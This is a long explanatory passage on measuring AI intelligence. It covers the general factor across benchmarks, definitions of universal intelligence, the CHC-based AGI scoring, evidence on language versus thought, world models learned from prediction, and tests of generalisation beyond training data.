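Even with the time trend removed, models released in the same month might be good or bad at everything together for several reasons. They learn from much the same writing on the internet, but some developers can afford to train on far more of it. Training on more of this text improves a model's knowledge of both history and chemistry. This resembles Thomson's sampling account of human intelligence, with pieces of training data in place of the small elements of the mind.

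Developers also know which benchmarks their customers and rivals will look at. Richer developers, like the invented companies with larger training budgets, can afford more practice material for all of them. This would strengthen the correlations between famous benchmarks even without any transfer, so the general factor might be weaker on tests that developers had never seen. Epoch AI suggests testing this with an unusual benchmark, but notes that outsiders can't easily tell what is unusual for a model without knowing its training data.

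Many models are also related to each other. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, point out that most of the thousands of models on one popular leaderboard are adaptations of a small set of originals. Five hundred versions of ten originals provide little more information than ten models would, just as testing 50 members of one family reveals less about a country than testing 50 strangers. Ilić and Gignac removed models with similar names and the same size, and found much the same results in their larger and smaller samples, but this filter could have missed related models with different names.

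Size, meaning the number of adjustable values (parameters) in a model, is easier to study because developers of openly available models publish it. Among Ilić and Gignac's models, size correlated at 0.54 with the general factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis by Ryan Kearns, argues that the factor mostly reflects model size and proposes a method, the structured capabilities model, to correct for this.

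The method changes ordinary factor analysis in two ways. It treats a model's size as an influence on each of its abilities, which influence its scores. It also assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability increases, starting at the score expected from guessing and flattening out near 100%. On a task with two possible answers, where guessing gives 50%, the method replaces a score s with the logarithm of (s − 0.5)/(1 − s), so an improvement from 90% to 95% counts about twice as much as one from 75% to 80%.

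Kearns applied both methods to 4,395 models and 19 types of puzzle, such as detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as they change hands. Ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors jointly explained. The structured capabilities model produced two large factors, which accounted for 41% and 36%, and a smaller one, which accounted for 14%. The first was strongest in simple counting and parsing, the second in tasks such as sarcasm and logical deduction, and the third in keeping track of changes over several steps.

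Kearns concludes that size created the illusion of a single general factor, but the thesis's own results don't support this. When Kearns used the S-shaped curve but left size out, the split was almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The curve therefore broke up the dominant factor, and adding size changed little. Two large factors also don't rule out a general one, since the method allows factors to correlate, as Thurstone's abilities did.

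In a simpler and more informative analysis in the thesis, Kearns predicted each score from the model's size alone and kept only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. The average correlation between the puzzles fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the share of variance explained by the first component fell from about 62% to 49%. Models that were good for their size at one kind of puzzle still tended to be good for their size at the others. Like release date, size explains part of the general factor but leaves a substantial part unexplained. None of these studies corrects for date, size and amount of training data together, so nobody yet knows how much of the general factor would remain after doing so.

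### Better ways to measure abilities

We can compare the one-ability and several-ability accounts by how well they predict scores. Kearns left out each type of puzzle in turn and predicted how the best AI models would score on it. The structured capabilities model had a lower average error than a method based on principal components (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant.

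Krumdick and colleagues ran a larger test, with 65 models and 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. They started from a standard formula in educational testing, which gives the probability that a model answers a question correctly:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

Here θ is the model's ability, d is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. In the basic version, each model has a single ability. The researchers' version has a general ability that affects every question, plus several other abilities that matter more for some questions than others.

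Using a new model's answers to only 16 well-chosen questions, the version with several abilities predicted that model's scores on 112 other tasks with an average error of less than 7 percentage points, which was better than the version with one ability. The general ability must carry a lot of information for 16 questions to predict so many scores this well, but the other abilities add information that it doesn't capture. The main analysis left out reasoning models, although a preliminary check suggested that the results apply to them as well.

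These methods all infer abilities from which models succeed on which questions, so they can't easily separate two abilities that developers have always improved together. ADELE, a method that Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead starts by rating how much of various abilities and kinds of knowledge each question requires, using written descriptions of each level. A question might require little knowledge of science but a lot of logical reasoning. If a model correctly answers most questions at level 2 of logical reasoning, about half at level 3 and few at level 4, its logical reasoning is at level 3.

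The ratings can also reveal a benchmark with poor construct validity, such as a supposed test of reasoning whose questions mostly require specialist knowledge. A model's level depends on the questions it can answer, so adding older or smaller models to the table doesn't change that level, whereas the general factor can grow or shrink whenever the sample changes.

A different weakness of ADELE is that people have to decide in advance which abilities to rate, and their list may suit human minds better than language models. Hard questions also tend to demand several abilities at once, which makes it difficult to tell which of them a model lacked. Krumdick and colleagues list its data as covering 16,108 questions but only 15 models. That many questions is enough to profile each model, but 15 models are too few to establish whether models that are strong in one ability tend to be strong in the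 others.

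## Can all minds be ranked on one scale of intelligence?

We can use the general factor to compare members of one group who all took the same tests. We can't use it to determine whether a person is more intelligent than a squirrel or a chess program, because squirrels and chess programs can't take a vocabulary test. To rank every mind on one scale, we would need a definition of intelligence that applies to all of them.

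### A formula for any agent

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter reached this definition by summing up what many psychologists' definitions had in common, then expressed it mathematically.

In their framework, an agent is anything that takes actions and receives observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a few rounds and change its guess.

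The agent's universal intelligence is a weighted sum of its results:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which is at most 1. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

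The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the focus on decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the weights.

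Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, has very low universal intelligence because it can only play chess. A crude program that records which actions have led to rewards would score higher, since it would do slightly better than chance in a vast number of environments. Legg and Hutter were unsure how well people would score, but they thought some learning algorithms might score nearly as high, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the senses.

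Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledged in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes it hard to build a practical test.

A deeper problem is that a program's length depends on the programming language or, in the theory's terms, the reference machine that runs it. Suppose there are only two environments. In one language, the first takes 3 bits to describe and the second takes 10. In another language, the lengths are reversed. Anna earns a reward of 0.9 in the first environment and 0.1 in the second, while Ben earns 0.1 and 0.9. In the first language, Anna scores 0.9/8 + 0.1/1,024, or about 0.113, and Ben scores about 0.013. In the second language, they swap scores.

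Changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description, which hardly matters for very long programs. But short programs carry most of the weight, and seven extra bits divide an environment's weight by 128. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments with descriptions of up to 100 bits almost completely determine an agent's score, although nearly all environments are more complex.

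Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how much the choice of reference machine can matter. They started with AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on a given reference machine. They then constructed another machine that puts almost all the weight on one environment, where AIXI's usual first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. AIXI's score on this new machine is close to zero. They also showed that any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, gets close to the top score on some machine.

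Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural, but they knew of no satisfactory rule for which machines are natural. So the formula gives a single ranking only after someone has chosen what counts as simple.

### Why skill alone doesn't count

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill. By this definition, a system is more intelligent if it gains more skill from the same prior knowledge and the same amount of experience, especially on tasks very different from those it practised. For example, a program that reaches a given standard at chess after a thousand games is more intelligent than one that starts with the same knowledge but needs ten million games.

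To argue against measuring skill alone, Chollet describes a program that barely generalises. It stores a good action for each of a huge number of situations in a video game. In a new situation, it copies the action from the most similar stored one. With enough stored situations it could play extremely well, but adding more would never help it play a different game. Developers can therefore raise a program's skill at a task, without making it generalise better, by adding data or building in their own knowledge of the task.

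OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found within days ways to beat it reliably. The system was also limited to 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it using abilities that would also help with other things. That inference doesn't hold for a machine that acquired its skill in another way.

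Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning leaves out part of what people mean by the word. Someone who took twenty years to become a brilliant doctor is still good at solving medical problems. *On the measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet written as a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is only that. Chollet doesn't claim to have found the one true definition, and agrees that skill is the right measure for anyone who only wants a machine to do a particular task.

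Chollet also rejects a single absolute scale, because efficiency depends on which tasks we include. For instance, people are good at finding a short route through a small set of points but bad at finding the longest route. He therefore recommends measuring AI on tasks that matter to people, and designed the ARC puzzles for this purpose.

### The case against a ladder of minds

Technology writer Kevin Kelly goes further in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on the website The Technium. He argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. No scientific measure ranks a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, but is much worse than people at other kinds of thinking.

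Kelly also argues that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do each thing less well than a specialist. He concludes that no single machine will outperform people at everything they do.

David Wolpert and William Macready's no-free-lunch theorems, published in 1997, seem to prove that such trade-offs are unavoidable. They show that any two problem-solving methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems.

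For example, a lamp is either on or off on each of three days, which makes eight possible histories. Someone sees the first two days and predicts the third. Whatever they saw, two histories remain possible, one with the lamp on and one with it off. Any rule is therefore right in exactly four of the eight histories, so "same as yesterday" does no better than "the opposite of yesterday".

This result depends on giving all eight histories equal weight, but real lamps tend to stay as they are. If a lamp has a 90% chance of staying in the same state from one day to the next, "same as yesterday" is right 90% of the time and "the opposite of yesterday" only 10%.

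Giving every possible history equal weight also makes patterns extremely rare. If we write each possible 100-day history as 100 bits, fewer than one in a thousand can have a description shorter than 90 bits. The others are close to random noise, from which no mind could learn much. An average over all possible problems therefore consists mostly of noise, and is a poor guide to performance in a world with regularities such as seasons and gravity. Chollet similarly argues that the tasks that matter in our universe are not a uniform sample of all possible tasks. The theorems don't apply to the Legg-Hutter formula because it gives simple environments more weight.

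The theorems show that every learner needs some assumptions about the world. Two minds' assumptions may therefore suit different problems, as Kelly would expect. But one mind's assumptions may also be better than another's for almost every problem people care about.

### LeCun and Hassabis on human intelligence

Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. Machines easily beat people at chess, for instance, because people have too little memory to search through enough possible moves.

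LeCun and his co-authors developed the argument two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that even Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, and that we don't notice how narrow our abilities are because we can't perceive our own blind spots. They add that a system with limited resources will do better if it concentrates on fewer tasks, so an AI that both predicts how proteins fold and does laundry is unlikely to match a specialist at either.

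Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X in December 2025 that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent. But he considered brains general in the sense of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation. He argued that such a system could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and today's large AI models come close to this. He also found it amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747.

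We can't learn much about intelligence from the comparison with a Turing machine, because a cheap laptop could also carry out any computation if it had unlimited time and memory. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people's time and memory are limited, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Hassabis's point about chess and aircraft is stronger, because it concerns what people have done. Chollet, who also calls human intelligence specialised, is impressed by how far it extends beyond the tasks that shaped its evolution. The two sides seem to agree on most of the facts, but they disagree about whether "general" should mean broad across the tasks people care about or across all possible tasks.

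LeCun's view allows for machines to overtake people. Goldfeder and colleagues propose that AI research aim for a system that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly the system learns, much as Chollet would.

### Better at everything

Suppose we score minds from 0 to 100 on two abilities, language and spatial reasoning. One mind scores 90 and 40, and another scores 60 and 60. With equal weights, the first has the higher average, 65 against 60. If language counts for 30% of the total, the first mind's score falls to 55 and the second ranks higher. The scores don't determine which weights to use, so the two minds can't be ranked overall until somebody chooses them.

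A third mind scores 95 on both tests. It beats the other two however we weight the tests, and rescaling either test wouldn't change that as long as higher scores still meant better performance. Mathematicians say the third mind dominates the other two. So one mind can be more intelligent than another even if intelligence has many dimensions and no single scale exists.

Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post replying to Kevin Kelly, uses baseball to make this argument. Playing centre field requires running, throwing, hitting and other skills. The post's author is far worse at all of them than every professional centre fielder, so is clearly a worse centre fielder. One reader objected that we know which skills centre field requires but have no such list for intelligence.

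Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates another across all computable environments, because for any agent we can construct an environment that rewards exactly what it does and punishes a rival for acting differently. "Better at everything" must therefore mean better at everything on some chosen list, such as all the tasks people do.

Dominance also becomes rarer as the list of abilities grows. If ten abilities were unrelated and there were no ties, one mind would beat the other at all ten in only 1 of 512 random pairs on average. Positive correlations between abilities make dominance more common.

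Trade-offs are a weaker obstacle than Kevin Kelly suggests. They limit what a designer can do with fixed resources, but a machine can have far more memory, data and computing power than a brain. It also doesn't need to match the best specialised machine at each task to surpass people at all of them. An AI could be slightly worse at protein folding than the best specialised program and still be much better than any person. Whether anyone will build a system that surpasses people at everything is an empirical question, and we can't answer it by counting the dimensions of intelligence.

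### Scoring AI on human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and level of ten abilities. The list is based on CHC theory, a hierarchy of human abilities that psychologists derived from test scores. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

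| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

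GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 on every line, so it scores higher with any reasonable weights. Its distance from human level depends much more on the weights, because it has 97% of the available points for knowledge, literacy and mathematics but only 27% for the three kinds of memory. Hendrycks and colleagues say that other weights could be reasonable and recommend reporting the whole profile. They warn that a system with 90 points but no ability to store new memories would have a kind of amnesia.

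The scale also stops at human level. A model that proves famous theorems can get at most 10 points for mathematics, so the total shows how much of the human profile a model covers, not how far it exceeds people.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Definition of AGI* website gives the same two totals, but both models are now old, so the totals are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. The definition also hasn't settled public arguments about AGI. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, reports that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Gary Marcus, a co-author of the CHC-based definition, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester complains that Marcus then argued from a different list of requirements.

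Goldfeder and colleagues object that a definition based on people can't be called general, and that it leaves out useful tasks no person can do. This is a fair criticism of the word "general", but Hendrycks and colleagues set out to measure human-level AI, and a list of human abilities is suitable for that.

A more practical objection is that human categories of ability may not fit machines. Psychologists grouped abilities by how scores vary among people, and when Ilić and Gignac looked for similar groups in language models, they did not find the four they expected. Memory is one example of a possible mismatch. A language model can take in an entire software project at once, while a person can keep only a few items in mind. But without added tools or further training, the model retains nothing from one conversation to the next, whereas a person remembers some of today's events next year.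 Hendrycks and colleagues consider using huge inputs in place of lasting memory a workaround that hides a weakness. The workaround may still be all a user needs for a task that takes an hour.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose measuring how broadly and reliably a model performs instead of looking for an underlying intelligence. They warn that two models with the same average score can be very different if one fails only the hardest tasks and the other fails trivial ones. Their proposed measure of generality is highest when a model succeeds on easier tasks and fails only beyond some level of difficulty. But this requires agreement on which tasks are harder. In the coffee-mug study, the kinds of question that were easiest for people tended to be hardest for models, so a model could look erratic when tasks are ordered by their difficulty for people,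 but consistent when they are ordered by their difficulty for the model.

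## Is skill with language the same as the ability to think?

Hendrycks and colleagues score reading and writing separately from reasoning about new problems. We often assume that someone who explains something clearly has thought it through, and a chatbot's fluent answers can lead us to assume the same of it. Whether that assumption is justified depends on how closely language and reasoning are connected, and on what a machine can learn from text.

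### People who reason without language

Aphasia is a loss of language after brain damage, often from a stroke. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, tested two people with severe aphasia, S.A. and G.S. Neither could reliably work out who splashed whom in a sentence like "The diver splashed the dolphin".

In one test, the two patients saw one list of numbers turn into another and had to find the rule. For example, copying the last number to the front turns 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7. S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40, which was not significantly different from the comparison group's results. On a test of choosing the missing piece of a pattern, as in Raven's matrices, they scored 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average for their age.

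The researchers also scanned healthy adults to see whether the brain's language areas respond more strongly to harder reasoning. In an easy problem, large blocks can't be yellow, and this block is large, so it isn't yellow. A harder problem uses the same rule, but this block is yellow, so it isn't large. The language areas responded to both problems, because people had to read the sentences, but no more strongly to the harder one. Finding number rules did produce a small extra response, less than a quarter as strong as the response to language.

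Finding rules and completing patterns mainly activated the multiple demand network, a set of brain areas that respond to many kinds of difficult task. People with damage to this network tend to have lower fluid intelligence. The harder block problems activated different areas, so reasoning may not be a single process in the brain either.

*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews a wider range of evidence. Other patients with severe aphasia can do mathematics, find their way around and work out what someone else believes. Some deaf children grow up with little or no language because their parents don't know how to sign. They can still learn mathematics and reason about causes, although some of their reasoning develops late. Conversely, people with Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder, have intellectual disabilities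 but close to typical language, and some people with brain damage reason badly but speak well.

### Does language help people reason?

Larger groups of patients, however, seem to show a link between language and reasoning. Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, compared 37 stroke patients who had aphasia with 23 who did not. When asked to arrange pictures to tell a story, those with aphasia scored 35% on average and the others 61%. The gap was smaller, at 49% against 69%, when they had to find what was missing from a drawing, which takes less reasoning. Once the researchers adjusted for age, education, time since the stroke and the amount of brain damage, only the difference in arranging pictures was statistically significant. Baldo and colleagues conclude that language supports complex reasoning,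 perhaps because people talk themselves through problems.

The contrast between the two tasks is weaker than it looks. The gaps were 26 and 20 points, and more of the patients with aphasia scored in the clearly impaired range on the missing-part task (18.9%) than on the story task (13.5%). Their brain damage was also about four times as extensive. The analysis adjusted for the size of the damage but not its location, and the language areas lie close to areas used for reasoning, so one stroke can easily damage both. Two patients who reason well without language are therefore more informative than dozens who have lost some of both abilities, provided their language loss is as severe as it seems.

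Some imaging studies also find activity in language areas during reasoning. *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought* reports such activity in people whose first language is a sign language. But an area can be active during a task without being necessary for it. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* reports this pattern for understanding pictured events, based on scans of healthy people and tests of two people with extensive damage to the language areas. Watumull, in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, argues on theoretical grounds that language creates thoughts instead of merely expressing them. That view is hard to reconcile with patients like S.A. and G.S., at least for the kinds of thought that researchers have tested.

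However, both patients learned to speak long before they lost their language, so their cases don't show whether people need language to learn to reason. Baldo and colleagues describe Chelsea, a deaf woman who first encountered language at 32. She did well on several visual and spatial tasks but poorly on reasoning tasks such as Raven's matrices. Her case fits the idea that language helps reasoning develop, but people without language also miss most of what others could teach them, which could explain her poor scores.

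### Formal and functional competence

Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues applied the distinction between language and thought to AI by separating formal competence from functional competence (*Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, 2023). Formal competence is knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language. It includes grammar, word structure and the meanings of words (*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, 2025). Functional competence is the ability to understand and use language in the world. It draws on other abilities, such as logical reasoning, working out people's intentions and keeping track of a situation (*Large Language Models*, 2023).

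Suppose a recipe includes the sentence "Drain the pasta, then boil it." The sentence is grammatical, so a reader who knew only English grammar would not notice the mistake. Noticing it requires some knowledge of how pasta is cooked.

Mahowald and colleagues judged that the language models of early 2023 had surprisingly good formal competence but unreliable functional competence, which often required specialised training or help from other software. The evidence from brains doesn't show that language models will always have this weakness. Evolution produced separate systems for language and reasoning in people, but a machine might use one system for both or develop separate parts during training.

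Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025), in *What does it mean to understand language?*, suggest that the human language system first builds a shallow representation of a sentence's meaning, based on how people use words. It responds about as strongly to the nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sensible one. For deeper understanding, they propose, it passes the information to other systems, which model people's minds, physical objects or places. The evidence that this happens is good for the system that reasons about other people's beliefs, but still limited for most of the others.

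By this account, GPT-2, a language model from 2019, is one of the clearest examples of a system with only shallow understanding. Casto and colleagues are more cautious about later models. They cite evidence that some models trained only on text develop separate parts for language and for other kinds of thinking, much as brains do, although nobody built those parts in. They also say researchers disagree about how much meaning a system can learn from patterns in text.

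### What can a model learn by predicting text?

One argument is that predicting text well enough requires a model of what the text describes. For example, there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, and no collection of writing contains all their sums, so a system that memorised the sums it saw would fail on the rest. A system that learned to add would get them all right. Similarly, a system that kept track of who knows what in a detective story could predict the characters' next words better than one that only knew which phrases are common. Researchers call such an internal representation of a situation, and of how it changes, a world model.

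The opposing argument is that training rewards correct predictions however the system makes them. After "The glass fell onto the stone floor and", the word "shattered" is a good guess. A system could learn this because "glass", "fell" and "shattered" often occur together, without representing anything about glass or stone. If the glass falls onto a mattress, this shortcut gives a bad answer. But if mattresses are rare in the training text, the shortcut causes few errors during training.

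The computer scientist Kentaro Toyama takes a similar view in Scientific American's *You Can Probably Beat ChatGPT at These Math Brainteasers. Here’s Why*. He thinks that a correct answer to a logic puzzle shows only that ChatGPT's training data contained a lot of that logic. This claim is hard to refute for models trained on ordinary text, because outsiders don't know what the data contained. Researchers have therefore trained small models on artificial data, where they know both the data and the rules that produced it.

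Researchers often use the board game Othello to look for world models. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of 64 squares, and pieces trapped between two of the opponent's change colour. The model learns to predict the next move from only a list of the squares where players have moved. Researchers then train a probe, a simple program that reads information from the network's internal activity. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) discusses several teams that have used probes to recover the state of the board. That is evidence for a world model, since nothing in the training data describes the board directly.

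A successful probe shows that a model contains the information, but that alone doesn't show that the model uses it for new tasks. Vafa and colleagues tested this by giving game-playing models a little more training, to output the whole board. The models often got pieces wrong, yet the legal moves on the incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one. They had recovered enough of the board to predict the next move. Of the five types of network they studied, those whose predictions depended more on the true state of the board were also better at learning new tasks about it, such as judging which colour had more pieces.

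### Orbits without gravity

In the same paper, Vafa and colleagues trained a model on 10 million simulated solar systems, each written as a series of positions. The model predicted where planets would go next almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would be an exact match).

The simulations followed Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to

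m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers gave the model further training to predict this force, then searched for the formula that best described its answers. They did this for five different samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all nonsensical. A comparison system that received the masses, positions and velocities directly produced Newton's law every time.

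The comparison system had an advantage. A planet's own mass makes almost no difference to its path around a much heavier sun, so the orbit model could hardly have inferred that mass from positions alone. But it could have calculated the distance from those positions, and three of the five formulas left distance out.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol. At the start of training, the model could not tell that symbol 3,000 was next to symbol 3,001, and it never fully learned the order. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added small random errors to the training data so that the model learned to cope with its own mistakes.

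The new models learned different things depending on how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, a probe could recover the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (an R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the results reversed, and the probe recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999. The first model resembles Johannes Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses, and the second resembles Newton's explanation of those orbits by a force.

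So a general-purpose network can represent the force, but Liu and colleagues had to restrict it in a way they already knew suited Newton's law. The Keplerian model also made more accurate predictions, so better prediction did not lead to the deeper law. Still, orbits really are elliptical, and a model that represents the ellipse has learned more than which numbers tend to follow which. Many partial models lie between surface patterns and a full world model, and each is good enough for only some tasks.

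### A model that can't solve easy puzzles

Aatish Bhatia's sliding-tile model is a clear example of a partial model. To make the training data, Bhatia scrambled the 15 puzzle a million times and had a conventional program, the teacher, solve each board. A language model that had never seen any other text then learned to predict the teacher's moves.

Bhatia tested the model on 3,000 new random boards. It made the same moves as the teacher on 2,996 of them, solved two more with different moves and failed on the other two. It can't have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible arrangements and the model had trained on only a million.

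Yet the model failed on a board that was one move from being solved. It made a few unnecessary moves, then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed when the puzzle was already solved and it only had to output a full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%. People, by contrast, learn to finish an almost solved board long before they can solve a scrambled one.

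The difference comes from the training data. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards probably include none that close. The model had learned to solve scrambled boards because it had practised on almost nothing else.

Every training solution included a board one move from being solved, so the model had predicted the correct last move a million times. But it had always reached that board after a long series of moves and had never started from it. Vafa and colleagues argue that a model with a true world model should treat two histories alike if they lead to the same state. Bhatia's model may have tracked the tiles quite accurately, but it treated the same board differently depending on the moves that led to it.

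The example shows that excellent performance on new problems can come from a method that fails on much easier ones. It doesn't show how often this happens in commercial language models, which train on far more varied text. A few thousand easy boards in the training data would probably have fixed this failure, but a developer can only add them after realising they are missing.

### Training beyond text prediction

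In January 2025, Quanta Magazine reported research showing that models trained only to predict the next word are fundamentally limited on problems that require combining the solutions to smaller ones. But by then, developers were already training reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 in other ways. Today's leading models go through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Their proofs of famous theorems count as functional competence, but we can't tell from them how much of the ability came from predicting text.

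Tools make it harder still to say what the model itself can do. Schepanowski and Ling (2025) gave four general language models the 8-puzzle, a smaller version of Bhatia's, and did not let them run code. Even when another program supplied the valid moves, none of the models solved any puzzles. A model that could write and run a short search program might have solved them all. That would satisfy a user but tell a researcher little about whether the model can plan without tools. Kean and colleagues note that people also use words, digits and diagrams to store intermediate results, so relying on outside help doesn't make a system unlike a human thinker.

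Reinforcement learning removes one reason for shallow learning, because it rewards a model for solving the problem even if the solution is unlike the training text. But it still rewards any shortcut that produces the right answer, and the model still trains only on the problems its developers choose. If Bhatia had rewarded the model for solving random boards instead of having it copy the teacher, the model would still almost never have started from an easy board.

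## How well do models solve problems unlike their training data?

Bhatia created all of the sliding-tile model's training data and so could work out why the model failed. Outsiders can't do this for a commercial model, because the leading companies keep their training data secret. When a chatbot solves a problem, outsiders usually can't tell whether it worked out the answer or had already seen it.

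Contamination means that test questions, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. Even developers who want to prevent it will find that difficult, because a search for a question's exact wording will miss translations, paraphrases and forum posts about the answer.

Researchers can test models on problems unlike their training data by changing familiar questions, writing new ones and keeping them secret, or posing problems nobody has solved.

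### Changing familiar questions

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, into templates and used a program to fill in new names and numbers. A model that has learned the method should do equally well on every version, but models generally did worse when the numbers changed. The drop was tiny for GPT-4o and about nine percentage points for one small model.

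Adding an irrelevant detail lowered accuracy much more. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190 whatever their size, yet some models subtracted the five. On questions like this, accuracy fell by about 65 percentage points for the most affected model and 17 for o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

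*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi et al., 2025) took 68 multiple-choice questions from medical exams and replaced each correct answer with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct choice. Accuracy fell by 9 points for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, and by 38 for Llama 3.3, which doesn't reason at length before answering.

These drops probably overstate how much the models had memorised, because the changes also made the questions harder. A doctor choosing "None of the other answers" has to be sure that every other option is wrong, whereas the original question only required recognising the best one. Pupils may also assume that they should use every number in a word problem. Without giving people the same altered questions, we can't separate memorisation from extra difficulty. The differences between models are more informative, and in both studies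 reasoning models were among those that handled the harder changes best.

All of these models are now old. The coffee-mug study, which included altered versions of well-known riddles, is a better guide to the models of late 2026. The weakness has become much rarer, though some of these models still missed the changed detail. Such mistakes were a small share of the errors, and the best model got nearly every question right.

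Altered questions also resemble the originals. A developer who knows about the kiwi problem can generate thousands of word problems with irrelevant details and train a model on them. The model would then do well on the test but might still fail on a kind of change that nobody had thought of.

### Writing new puzzles

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system handles tasks it hasn't practised, in line with his definition of intelligence as efficient learning. In ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A rule, such as recolouring the largest shape, turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but harder rules, which may combine several steps or depend on context. People with no training can solve all of its puzzles, according to *ARC Prize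 2025* (2026), a technical report from the foundation that runs the tests.

The foundation publishes some puzzles for practice and keeps others hidden. It tests commercial models on a semi-private set, which it has to send to the companies' servers, and runs contest entries offline on a fully private one.

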